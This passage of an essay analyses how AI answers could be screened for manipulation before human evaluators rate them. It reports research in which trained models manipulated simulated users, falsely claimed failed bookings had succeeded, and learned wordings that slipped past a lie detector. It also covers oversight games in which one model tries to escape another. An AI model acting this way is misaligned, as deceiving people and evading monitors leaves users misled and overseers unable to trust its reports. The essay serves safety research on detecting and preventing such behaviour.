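Christiano was more hopeful about images. Saunders quotes his account of a game, inspired by Geoffrey Irving, in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One debater might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then that two lines forming a 60-degree angle separate the left ear from the background. The claims continue down to a single pixel, which the judge looks at if the debaters still disagree. After three rounds, Christiano believed an honest debater could win quite easily. A group could then classify the picture by following the same claims upwards from the pixels, although no member ever saw a cat.

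Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) tested a much simpler version with handwritten digits in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI debaters saw the whole digit, while the judge saw only a few pixels that the debaters revealed in turn. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. A few well-chosen fragments can evidently carry a lot of information when two debaters with opposite aims each choose half of them. But the experiment couldn't test security, because the judge was a small program that no argument could turn against its task. The number of possible inputs was also rather large by Christiano's standard. There are about 2⁴⁸ ways to choose six pixels from an image of that size, compared with about 2²⁷ inputs in his smaller set.

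A commenter on Saunders's essay thought the cat game would fail for categories people can't explain. Most people can tell two similar-looking friends apart in photographs, but few could say which angle or distance distinguishes them. An honest debater would have no simpler claim to offer, so the argument would never reach the pixels.

### Doubts about competitiveness, and the missing test

A method that loses so many human abilities may produce less useful AI systems than ordinary training does. Evan Hubinger, who published *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* in August 2019, told Dai he thought low-bandwidth oversight was unlikely to be competitive. He expected developers to filter out strange inputs instead, which would again require recognising hazards. Dai replied that Christiano had been evenly split between high and low bandwidth when he last discussed the choice.

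Christiano became less confident in the details of his 2016 proposal. In a note added to it, he wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". Interest also seems to have faded. Years later, someone searched the forum LessWrong and found only one passing mention of meta-execution or security amplification in the previous three years. One reader compared the proposal to a bureaucracy, which doesn't necessarily behave well even if its officials do.

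Security amplification also can't directly protect an overseer from the model she is training, as Christiano pointed out from the start. Each round of his plan ends with training a new model to match the group, and someone who understands what that model is doing has to oversee the training. An RLHF evaluator who rates a policy's answers is in that overseer's position. A developer could still use the rule about small inputs for narrow subjects such as drug interactions, but would need another way to find out what the policy knows and has left out.

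Nobody appears to have tested the central claim, that a group whose members see only small pieces is harder to attack than one person who sees everything. Christiano wrote a working demonstration of meta-execution and spent part of a summer using it for programming. This made him more optimistic about the idea, though he was still unsure that it was a practical way to automate programming. Ought, a research organisation, studied whether people could solve problems by dividing them into short tasks, but its participants could read ordinary text. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 on how people could get correct answers from experts in subjects they didn't know. That is a looser test because the evaluators could read whole arguments. A later version of the pixel experiment lets the judge see 4 of an image's 36 sections, but its judge is also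 a program.

Christiano noted in 2016 that people could run the main experiment without waiting for powerful AI. Researchers could show sound and misleading arguments whole to one group of volunteers and have a second group judge the same arguments in pieces of a few words. If the second group accepted fewer of the misleading arguments but still recognised most of the sound ones, splitting the arguments would have made the volunteers harder to mislead. If they accepted fewer of both, that would suggest they had stopped following the arguments.

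## Choosing who does the screening

Unless a developer splits every answer into tiny pieces, a screener has to read the whole answer before the evaluator does. The screener could be a person, another AI model or even the policy that wrote the answer. It has to recognise judgment hazards without sharing the policy's blind spots. Ideally, it also exposes few people to those hazards and costs little enough to check thousands of answers a day, but no candidate meets all of these criteria.

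| Screener | Recognising hazards | Independence from the policy | People exposed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who never rate | Good with enough time and expertise | High | The screeners | High |
| A weaker, better understood model | Good for simple hazards only | Fairly high | None in routine use | Low |
| A separate model of equal strength | Good | Lower than it looks | None in routine use | Moderate |
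| The policy itself | Good in principle | Very low | None in routine use | Low |
| An opposing model | Good, if someone can judge its objections | Depends on its training | Whoever judges the objections | Moderate |
| A model that predicts the evaluator's reaction | Good for familiar hazards | Depends on its training | People who supply examples for it | Low after training |

### Screeners can fall for the same argument

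A screener can be persuaded by the same argument it is supposed to stop. To recognise that the clotting argument in the warfarin answer would persuade an evaluator, a screener has to understand the argument, and may then believe it. Adding a second screener to check the first one's decision has the same problem, because the second would also have to understand the argument. A screener that can't understand the argument won't believe it, but also won't know to stop it.

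Plausible explanations can mislead AI models too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 AI models judge answers to questions about images, including charts and medical scans. Each model saw the same answers with and without an explanation that supported them. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, but only 29.7% when they saw an ordinary one. Explanations that used deliberate persuasion techniques, such as threats, had almost the same effect as ordinary ones. When a model had called an answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation led it to accept the same answer more than a third of the time, compared with 10% of the time for empty filler.

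With explanations, the models also rejected fewer correct answers (12.6% instead of 23.3%), so they became more lenient in general. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could miss the problem. The questions were hard for these models, and a screener might do better on easier ones. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna was vulnerable on another set of questions.

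Giving the screener a narrower task can help. A model that only has to find out whether Harlow's trial exists can search for it without considering the clotting argument. But narrow tasks leave gaps, because the clotting argument would pass a check of its individual facts. The developer could also show the screener the policy's conclusion but not its reasoning. In the image experiment, this would have stopped more wrong answers, but also more correct ones. Warning the models to be careful, or telling them to solve the problem themselves first, gave limited and inconsistent protection.

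Another reply to the regress is to choose a screener that is fooled by different answers than the evaluator is. Suppose a certain kind of misleading answer fools the screener 30% of the time and the evaluator 40% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, 12% of these answers will fool both. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between the mistakes of three leading AI models. With that correlation, about 25% of the answers would fool both the screener and the evaluator.

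It also helps if the screener has no influence on the rating. If the clotting argument convinces a screener who can only pass or stop answers, the evaluator sees the same answer she would have seen without a screen. The mistake does little extra harm unless she trusts whatever gets through and checks it less carefully. But a screener who rewrites or summarises answers does influence the rating.

### People who screen but never rate

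A developer could employ people to screen answers and keep them apart from the evaluators, much as some crime laboratories do with case managers. These screeners could have an hour for an answer that an evaluator must judge in three minutes, and a pharmacist could screen the answers about drugs. They have not been trained on the policy's outputs, so they are independent of the policy in a way that an AI model trained on similar data is not. But their psychology is much like the evaluators', so flattery or a confident tone may sway both.

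Human screeners are also expensive. At ten minutes an answer, screening 100,000 answers would take about 16,700 hours, which is a year of full-time work for eight people. A developer could reduce the cost by using people only where a model's confidence is low.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a division of labour between an AI fact-checker and human raters at Google DeepMind. Both checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI fact-checker, which could use a search engine, was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used agreement between runs as a measure of confidence. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the majority verdict of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with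 60.5% for the fact-checker. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers chose the cut-off for low confidence using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. The method also depends on the model having low confidence when it is wrong. A manipulative answer that makes the model confidently wrong would never reach a human screener, so a developer should also send people a random sample of the answers the model passes with high confidence.

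What an AI assistant shows human screeners affects their accuracy. On the 280 difficult sentences, raters who saw only search results and quotations from sources were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for raters without help. Also showing them the assistant's reasoning and verdict made them more likely to repeat its mistakes. In a later round, raters with more practice gained nothing from the sources, and showing them the assistant's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. An assistant that helps new screeners may need to change as they gain experience.

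### Weaker models, equal models and the policy itself

A weaker model is less likely to be capable of elaborate deception, and developers have had longer to study it. Its main weakness is that it can't recognise good answers that are beyond it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared AI judges' verdicts with known correct answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it approved wrong answers when it would have made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it couldn't give them credit for questions it got wrong itself. A weak model screening for misleading claims would therefore stop some of a strong policy's best answers. It should do better with hazards that need no expertise to spot, such as an appeal for a good rating.

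A separate model of equal strength understands more, but it may share the policy's mistakes even if another company built it. Hossain and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their mistakes had been independent. The researchers estimate how much independent evidence a group of n judges provides with the formula

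effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their mistakes. With a correlation of 0.56, three judges count as only about 1.4.

Using models from different companies barely helped. The average correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The average correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was only 0.07. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. It isn't clear why, and neither study tested whether models fall for the same manipulative messages.

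Combining a strong screener with a weaker one may therefore work better than using either alone. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok together. On another dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. A screen could instead stop any answer that at least one model flags. Models that make unrelated mistakes will then catch more hazards together, but their false alarms will add up too.

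The policy itself is the cheapest candidate. According to Christiano's parity argument, it should be about as good at recognising a manipulative message as at writing one. But if the policy accepts the clotting argument, a copy of it probably will too. Retraining the copy may not change much. Hossain and colleagues trained pairs of judges that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and the correlation between their mistakes was 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. AI judges also tend to favour their own answers. And if a policy were misleading people deliberately, it could approve its own misleading answers. A developer could still use the policy as an extra screener, provided it can only block answers and can't overrule another screener that blocks one.

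### A model rewarded for finding manipulation

A neutral screener might overlook a subtle hazard, so a developer could instead reward an opposing model for finding one. For the warfarin answer, the opponent might point out that no database lists Harlow's trial and that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. This is a form of debate, as in the experiment with handwritten digits.

Someone has to judge the objections, or the opponent would do best by objecting to everything. The judge reads both the answer and the objection, and either could be manipulative. The evidence that debate helps human raters is mixed. Jain and colleagues showed some raters two AI-written cases, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. These raters did no better than those without help, although they didn't become too trusting either. This was a weak test of debate because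 the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides, and the raters may have ignored the cases because they were so long.

A judge can settle a sample of objections instead of all of them. Tom Davidson, a researcher who works on risks from AI, suggests in *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) that people could thoroughly investigate 100 randomly chosen accusations of manipulation and reward whichever model was right. If manipulation occurs in 1% of cases, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one. If it occurs in 0.1%, the chance is only about 10%. Davidson acknowledges that this sample would probably miss a model that manipulates people very rarely, when the stakes are high.

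He also describes how an opposing model can cross-examine the policy. The opponent gives a copy of the policy a slightly different task, in which the policy's stated reason no longer applies, and checks whether the answer changes. In the warfarin example, the stated reason ibuprofen is safe is that the two drugs act on different parts of clotting. The opponent could ask about taking ibuprofen with clopidogrel instead, since both act on platelets. If the policy still calls the combination safe, its stated reason probably didn't produce the original answer. This would show that something is wrong even if nobody can find a flaw in the argument itself.

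### Predicting what the evaluator would conclude

A model could also predict how an evaluator would react, so that nobody has to read a hazardous answer. A commenter called Charlie proposed something similar under a blog post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues about the Google DeepMind research. He argued that a committee doesn't need to meet if an AI system can accurately predict what it would decide about a proposal, and that a real committee would be easier to manipulate than a prediction inside the AI system.

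A screen would predict the rating an evaluator would give an answer after a quick reading and the rating she would give after careful reflection, and it would stop the answer if the two differed widely. A reward model already predicts the first rating. Predicting the second is harder because it requires examples of careful judgments, which are expensive to collect. The advantage of using a model as the screen is that it could learn that appeals for sympathy raise ratings by a point without feeling sympathy itself.

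In their reply, Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. To check the predictions, some people would have to read some of the answers, and keep doing so because people's values change. The predictions are also least reliable for new kinds of manipulation, because the training data contains no evaluators' reactions to them. Prediction can greatly reduce the number of people exposed, but it can't eliminate exposure if the developer wants to know whether the screen works.

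### Davidson's detector models

Davidson's main proposal is to discover manipulation techniques under controlled conditions and then train screeners to recognise them. It has four steps.

1. Developers train a *persuader* model to convince people of claims already known to be true or false. It may manipulate them if that works. The developers keep it in a secure environment so that it can't escape.
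2. An *analyser* model studies the conversations and describes the techniques that the persuader used. It can be very capable because it also stays in the secure environment.
3. Developers train *detector* models to recognise those techniques. These can be much more limited, for example unable to plan far ahead, which makes it harder for them to collude with the policy.
4. The persuader tries again, but now a detector warns the people it is trying to convince. Any success is likely to depend on a new technique, which the analyser then describes. The cycle continues until the persuader stops finding new ones.

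The detectors could then screen answers, warn evaluators or provide a signal for training the policy not to manipulate people. Their results could also show how much a technique matters, for example, if models arguing for false claims use it three times as often as models arguing for true ones.

Davidson wants people to be able to understand every technique on the list. A person with enough time, and help from a simple AI model, should be able to check whether a text uses a given technique. People can then check a random sample of the detectors' decisions. The techniques would range from obvious ones, such as an appeal to emotion, to subtle ones, such as using the word "important" in two slightly different senses so that the conclusion doesn't follow. He also considers detectors that pick up patterns nobody can explain. These might catch more, but people couldn't tell whether they still worked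 in a new situation.

Developers would repeat this process for each new generation of models. They would train a copy of the new model as the persuader but release only the version without that training. The detectors would then already recognise the techniques the new model could invent, while the released model wouldn't have learned what the detectors can recognise. Davidson hopes this would keep the defence ahead of new models.

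One reply to the regress is to narrow the screener's task, as the proposal does. A detector only has to decide whether the clotting argument uses a technique on the list, not whether the argument is right. Some people still have to be exposed, because the persuader needs real people to practise on. Davidson's easy version uses paid online workers, while the more useful one uses the people who oversee AI models in practice, since some techniques may work only in their setting. Volunteers can at least give informed consent and hear afterwards which claims were false.

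Much of what misleads people may not involve a recognisable technique. Cai and colleagues compared 41 persuasion techniques and found no relationship between how rhetorical a technique was and how badly it misled AI judges. Plain explanations misled them just as much. If people respond similarly, detectors trained on rhetorical tricks would miss many misleading answers. Detectors for faults in reasoning, such as a word that changes meaning, might do better.

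Davidson guesses that his idea might let people supervise models trained with 100 times more effective computing power than they could otherwise manage, but he doubts that it would work for a superintelligent system. Some techniques may be impossible for people to understand, or may depend on a situation that the tests didn't include. A persuader that knew the purpose of the exercise might deliberately perform badly. The detectors examine individual texts, so they could miss a model that avoids saying anything good about a group it wants to undermine. The experiments would take time that a company in a race might not have, and a leaked list of powerful techniques could do harm. He thinks the benefits could be fairly large or very small, and that only experiments can show which.

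### When the policy is much more capable than its screener

The case for a weaker screener depends on how quickly its performance falls as the policy improves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games in which one AI model, the Guard, tries to stop another, the Houdini, from getting past it. They rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

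1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G and H are the scores of the Guard and the Houdini at that game. They then estimated how each score rises with a model's general ability, which they measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena.

The table gives their estimates for a Houdini rated 400 points above the Guard in general ability. On Chatbot Arena, a gap of that size means users should prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times out of 11.

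| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right side after hearing two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. These estimates already assume that the Guards use the best number of steps. Instead of facing the strongest model directly, a Guard first oversees a model slightly stronger than itself, which becomes the next Guard if all goes well. A developer could upgrade its screeners the same way. But every step has to succeed, and three steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed only 73% of the time.

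The decline sometimes had causes other than better deception. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were more likely to produce a hidden fault that worked, but no better at hiding a working fault from the Guard. In Debate, models with more general ability were better judges but hardly better debaters. How well a screener performs against a stronger policy may therefore depend heavily on the task, which is another reason to give the screener a narrow task that favours the defender.

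The games are only an analogy for screening. The researchers instructed the Houdini to defeat its Guard, whereas a policy trained with RLHF can become misleading without any such instruction. No human evaluator took part, so there was no rating to distort. A Guard loses the game if it misses one escape, but a screen can be useful even if it only reduces the number of misleading answers. Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of ability because persuasive answers may win votes. Engels and colleagues list RLHF among the settings they hope to study next. Their percentages are a good reason to test a screener again whenever the policy becomes more capable, though they don't predict how many hazards a screen would miss.

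### Who decides what the screen should stop

Whoever writes the criteria decides which answers evaluators can reward, and so partly controls the values the policy learns. Suppose a user asks how to cook a lobster, and the policy adds an argument that boiling it alive is cruel. A screen based on past ratings might treat the argument as emotional pressure and remove it. Evaluators would never see the argument, so it couldn't change their minds even if it were sound. The next screen would then learn from ratings of answers that lacked it.

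Wei Dai described a similar danger for society as a whole. If AI filters flagged anything out of character, they would also flag a person's honest but unexpected new moral view. Before the person expressed that view, their own AI assistant might warn them that other people's filters would become more likely to block them. Moral progress would then depend more on which views the filters predicted and let through than on what people thought. If the early filters were badly designed, they might be impossible to correct, because nobody could tell an honest critic from a manipulated one.

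Christiano, who preferred filters that judge a message by its effects, thought people could postpone difficult moral questions until the most dangerous period of AI development was over. A developer can't postpone them entirely, because users already ask chatbots about right and wrong. But it could send a random sample of blocked answers to a panel that has plenty of time and can change the screening criteria. The panel would be more independent if its members didn't work for the team that trains the policy.

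Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved even if AI raters become more accurate overall. People and AI models have different weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool one may not fool the other. Human values change, and an AI system is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them. Very capable AI raters might also sabotage the ratings. People can too, but institutions have long experience guarding against dishonest people.

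Bridgers and colleagues commented under the blog post that an action isn't in line with human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions. Charlie objected that people contradict themselves and that their conclusions can depend on what they happen to have read or how someone framed the arguments. He wanted AI systems to learn a version of human values that allows for these inconsistencies. His objection is a good reason not to let one hurried evaluator settle a moral question, but a weaker reason to leave people out of setting the criteria, since someone would still have to decide which inconsistencies to resolve. Bridgers and colleagues suggest a process in which people discuss a set of questions, an AI system turns their answers into draft rules, and the people then criticise the draft. The AI system can point out contradictions, but people make the final decision.

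Developers' 2025 disclosures relate only indirectly to screening. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters might always defer to an AI assistant that gives them the answer and a persuasive explanation. Jain and colleagues addressed this in their experiments by limiting what the assistant showed raters, who still saw the sentence they were judging. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update described tests of a finished model, not checks on individual answers before people rated them. Neither the experiments nor OpenAI's account includes a rule for withholding answers that might sway a rater, or a way for anyone outside the company to challenge such a rule.

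## How training pressure acts on the screen

Training can make a screen less effective even if no one changes the screen. It makes highly rated answers more common, and a hazardous answer can get a high rating only if it passes the screen. Over many rounds, the hazardous answers the policy still produces tend to be the ones the screen misses.

### Selection without any intent to deceive

Wei Dai pointed out that a policy may exploit a flaw in its overseer's judgment without planning to. The policy could be thinking about an unrelated subject in a way that happens to trigger the flaw, because training rewarded earlier versions for thinking that way. Since the training process does the searching for flaws, even an overseer who is smarter than the policy and can see some of its reasoning may find no planned attack there.

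A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. At the start, 90% of a policy's answers are honest and 10% are misleading. The screen always stops some wordings and always misses others, and it stops nine out of ten misleading answers. Evaluators rate honest answers 0.7 and misleading ones 1.0 if they see them, and the developer scores stopped answers 0. The formula for the best possible policy under RLHF, which multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(β × r), then gives these shares:

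| | Starting policy | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 90% | 82% | 18% |
| Misleading answers that the screen misses | 1% | 18% | 82% |
| Misleading answers that the screen stops | 9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The detection rate falls from 90% to almost nothing, although the screen is unchanged and the formula does not depend on what the policy knows about the screen. The developer would have trouble noticing this, because the screen stops 9% of answers at first and hardly any later, and the same drop would occur if the policy had become honest.

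Evan Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern but thought it manageable. He expected training to change a model slowly and continuously, so an overseer could search earlier versions for the point just before a flaw appeared and retrain from there. Dai replied that even a crude training process might find every possible attack with enough computing power, and he wasn't sure that future methods would be so gradual. Hubinger acknowledged that nobody yet knew how the overseer would recognise an attack in those earlier versions.

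### What a stopped output should do to training

The pressure on the screen depends partly on how the developer treats the outputs the screen stops. In another invented example, evaluators rate an honest answer 0.7 and a hazardous one 1.0 if it gets through. The screen wrongly stops 2% of honest answers and correctly stops a share d of hazardous ones, whatever their wording.

If stopped answers score 0, an honest answer scores 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.686 on average, because the screen wrongly stops one in 50. A hazardous answer scores 1 − d on average, where d is the share of hazardous answers the screen stops. Training therefore discourages hazardous answers once d exceeds 31.4%, so a fairly poor screen would be good enough, provided that it catches every kind of hazard at the same rate.

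Dropping stopped answers without a score, by contrast, only slows the policy's learning of the hazard, unless the screen stops every hazardous answer. Many training methods compare each score with a baseline, such as the average score, and make an answer more likely if it beats the baseline. If the baseline is 0.7, a hazardous answer that gets through and scores 1 beats it by 0.3, while one that the screen stops has no effect. The average push towards the hazard is therefore 0.3 × (1 − d), where d is the detection rate. At 90% detection, the policy learns the hazard a tenth as fast as it would without the screen. As hazardous answers become more common, the baseline rises and honest answers begin to fall below it.

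A reward model can make dropping even less effective. If it learns only from answers that evaluators saw, every hazardous answer in its data has a rating of 1.0. With enough examples, it will predict 1.0 for hazardous answers in general. The screen's detection rate then no longer affects how the policy's new answers are scored, unless the developer also screens those answers.

If the evaluator rates a rewritten version, the training pressure depends on how much the rewrite improves the answer. Suppose she rates a hazardous answer 0.6 after the screen rewrites it, still rates a rewritten honest answer 0.7, and training credits each rating to the original answer. At detection rate d, the hazardous answer then earns 1 − 0.4d on average, so the screen has to catch more than 75% of hazards for training to discourage them. If the rewrite raises the rating to 0.7, hazards earn at least as much as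 honest answers at every detection rate. Training therefore discourages bad answers less when the screen repairs them well. The developer could avoid this by scoring the original 0 and using the rating of the rewrite for something else.

| What the developer does with a stopped answer | An honest answer earns | A hazardous answer earns | Training discourages the hazard if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores it 0 | 0.686 | 1 − d | d is above 31.4% |
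| Scores it −1 | 0.666 | 1 − 2d | d is above 16.7% |
| Drops it (scores relative to the baseline) | 0 | 0.3 × (1 − d) | never |
| Credits it with the rating of a rewrite | 0.70 | 1 − 0.4d | d is above 75% |

The weak point in all of these calculations is that they assume the screen catches every kind of hazard equally often. In practice, it might stop 95% of answers that appeal for sympathy but only 10% of those that contain a subtly misleading argument, like the one about clotting factors and platelets. If stopped answers score 0, appeals for sympathy average 0.05 and misleading arguments average 0.90. Honest answers still average 0.686, so training removes the appeals for sympathy but makes misleading arguments more common.

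A high average detection rate can hide a hazard that the screen rarely catches. If the starting policy produces nine appeals for every misleading argument, the screen stops 86.5% of its hazards, far above the 31.4% that seemed to be enough. Once the appeals are gone and only misleading arguments remain, it stops 10%. The relevant detection rate is therefore the lowest one across all the hazards the policy might produce.

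A harsher penalty can help up to a point. Training stops favoring misleading arguments if each stopped answer scores below about −2.7. But the screen may stop honest answers on some subjects more than 2% of the time. At that penalty, honest answers on a subject with a 20% false-alarm rate would average only 0.02, and training would steer the policy away from them. No penalty works for a hazard that the screen stops no more often than it stops honest answers.

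### Model judges that filtered the training data

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested something close to a screen. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe, on ratings from simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers retrained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.

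In the conversations, users asked for help with a personal problem such as gambling, for advice about trying something harmful, for an opinion on a political question, or for help booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking system always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and theft when users wanted encouragement, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

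The model also learned to treat users differently. In one version, only 2% of the users with personal problems rewarded harmful encouragement. The model encouraged those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. In a follow-up experiment, the users' profiles differed only in color preference. Those who rewarded harmful replies liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use this to tell them apart.

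The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, veto harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter. Three dropped the vetoed conversations. Of these, one used a general instruction to look for harm, one a longer list of principles, and one a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. The fourth version used vetoed conversations as negative examples, which is closer to giving them a low score.

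All four often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best. With filtering, the booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The judge often missed this kind of steering, even though it could see the booking error and its instructions said that hiding an error from the user was deception. The screen in the calculation misses the misleading arguments in much the same way.

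Using vetoed conversations as negative examples had no clear advantage over dropping them. This may be because it would discourage the lies but can't discourage steering that the judge doesn't veto.

Screening failed differently in the conversations about personal problems and politics. The judge removed most of the harmful examples, and those left were mainly borderline cases that it rated harmless, but the model still learned to behave harmfully. A screen can therefore judge individual answers correctly and still fail to stop a trend, if training amplifies a slight tendency in the answers that pass. The reward calculation does not account for this because it treats each kind of answer separately.

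When the researchers asked one of the trained models to write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. It learned to do this from rewards for its replies alone, since they had not trained it on written reasoning. Some of the reasoning showed a willingness to manipulate users, supposedly for their own good, and in rare cases the model stated harmful motives. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence about intent. But a screen that checked the reasoning for admissions of bad intent would often have found only expressions of concern for the user.

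All the users in this study were simulated, and a booking system that never works is unusual. Critics also objected that the researchers had told the model which users were gullible. Micah Carroll, one of the two lead researchers, conceded in an online reply that this was a poor design choice, but argued that it had probably made the harmful behaviour harder to learn, since a model with safety training should be more careful with gullible people. The follow-up experiments support him, because the model generally learned the behaviour slightly faster when it wasn't told which users were gullible. Critics also concluded that users should not be the main source of feedback. Carroll replied that some weaknesses, such as being unable to see what a model has done, affect paid evaluators too.

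Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the individual paid evaluator who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on evaluators in general. A screen lacks this protection if the same model or rule checks every answer, because the model being trained then gets consistent feedback about the screen's gaps. In the arithmetic experiment by Egashira, Vero and colleagues, a model did not exploit a fault that worked only half the time. Switching unpredictably between screens with different gaps might therefore help, although nobody has tested this for human ratings.

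Making the judge more capable would narrow the gaps but not remove the incentive, because AI models that grade answers can be fooled too. Adding safety training during the process didn't help much either. Even when up to 75% of the training data came from standard safety datasets, the model still learned to give harmful encouragement. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that whether safety training helps or hurts depends on how the training environment is designed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says most attempts to train models not to manipulate have had mixed success or require cumbersome tests. It warns that rewarding true statements can inadvertently reward subtler deception.

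### How good the detector has to be

A later experiment varied the detection rate directly. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of about 65,000 requests, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI system whether anything unusual has happened recently. The system's notes include a record that the company's app recommended unsuitable content to children, which the truthful answer reports and the deceptive one denies.

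The detector was a simple classifier that looked for signs of lying in a language model's internal activity. Simulated evaluators preferred lies unless the detector flagged them, in which case a more expensive reviewer would reject them. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a fraction d of lies, a lie scores 2 − 3d points on average, so the truth should score higher once d exceeds one third.

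In practice, catching a third of lies was far from enough. In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to each request, and training reinforces the ones that the reward model scores highest. Policies trained this way lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught less than about 70–75% of lies, and their lies nearly always got past the detector used in training. The simple calculation probably failed because the detector did not catch all lies equally often. Cundy and Gleave found that it relied partly on how an answer was worded, so a policy could keep lying and avoid detection by changing the wording.

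With a detector that caught 95% of lies, one policy lied only 8% of the time. This is encouraging, but the researchers suggest it happened partly because, at about 90% detection, undetected lies were so rare in the data that the reward model never learned how well they scored. In a variation with a more powerful reward model, policies generally lied more at the same detection rate. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses, so a detection rate that was high enough in this experiment might be too low for them. However, detectors of this type tend to be more accurate on larger models.

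The rate of lying depended heavily on the training method. DPO kept it below 25% at realistic detection rates. DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and never tries new answers, so the policy has less opportunity to discover which answers get past the screen. But methods that let the policy try new answers generally produce better models, so a developer who chose DPO for this safety would give up some quality.

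Keeping the policy close to an honest starting model also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of the policy's answers were undetected lies when this restraint was weak, and lying fell close to zero when it was strong. Under the weakest restraint, every answer followed the same template, beginning with a note about responding with caution and then a vague reference to "initial reports". The policy arrived at these phrases, which got past the detector, through trial and error, as Dai's argument predicts.

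The experiment used a single dataset and rule-based evaluators, and it counted an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted the information provided. Flattery and selective emphasis are harder to define and detect. Still, the difference between the predicted threshold of 33% and the observed 70–75% is a good reason not to rely on the reward calculation alone.

### Rating a different output from the one that did the influencing

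Some hazards distort the ratings of other outputs. An answer that pleads for sympathy might make an evaluator more generous for the rest of the hour. *Decoupled approval* is a training method that removes the incentive to have this kind of effect. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), as part of their work on AI systems that can interfere with their own feedback.

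At each step, the system draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and submits the other to its supervisor for a rating. Training uses only that rating and applies it only to the rated action.

For example, a system can either do useful work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating the supervisor gives. In ordinary training, pressing the button gets 10 and working gets 1, so the system learns to press the button. With decoupled approval, the bonus goes to whichever action the supervisor is rating, whether or not the system took it. If the system has just pressed the button, working gets 11 and pressing gets 10. If it has just worked, working gets 1 and pressing gets 0. Working is ahead by one point either way, so the system learns to work.

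The general proof is short. Let k be the action the supervisor rates, δ(k) the rating it deserves, c the distortion caused by the action the system carried out, and g(k) the change to the policy that would make k more likely. The average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) × g(k)] = E[δ(k) × g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)].

The two terms separate because the system draws the two actions independently. The average of g(k) over the policy's own actions is zero, since making some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. The distortion therefore adds nothing to the average update, even if the supervisor never notices it.

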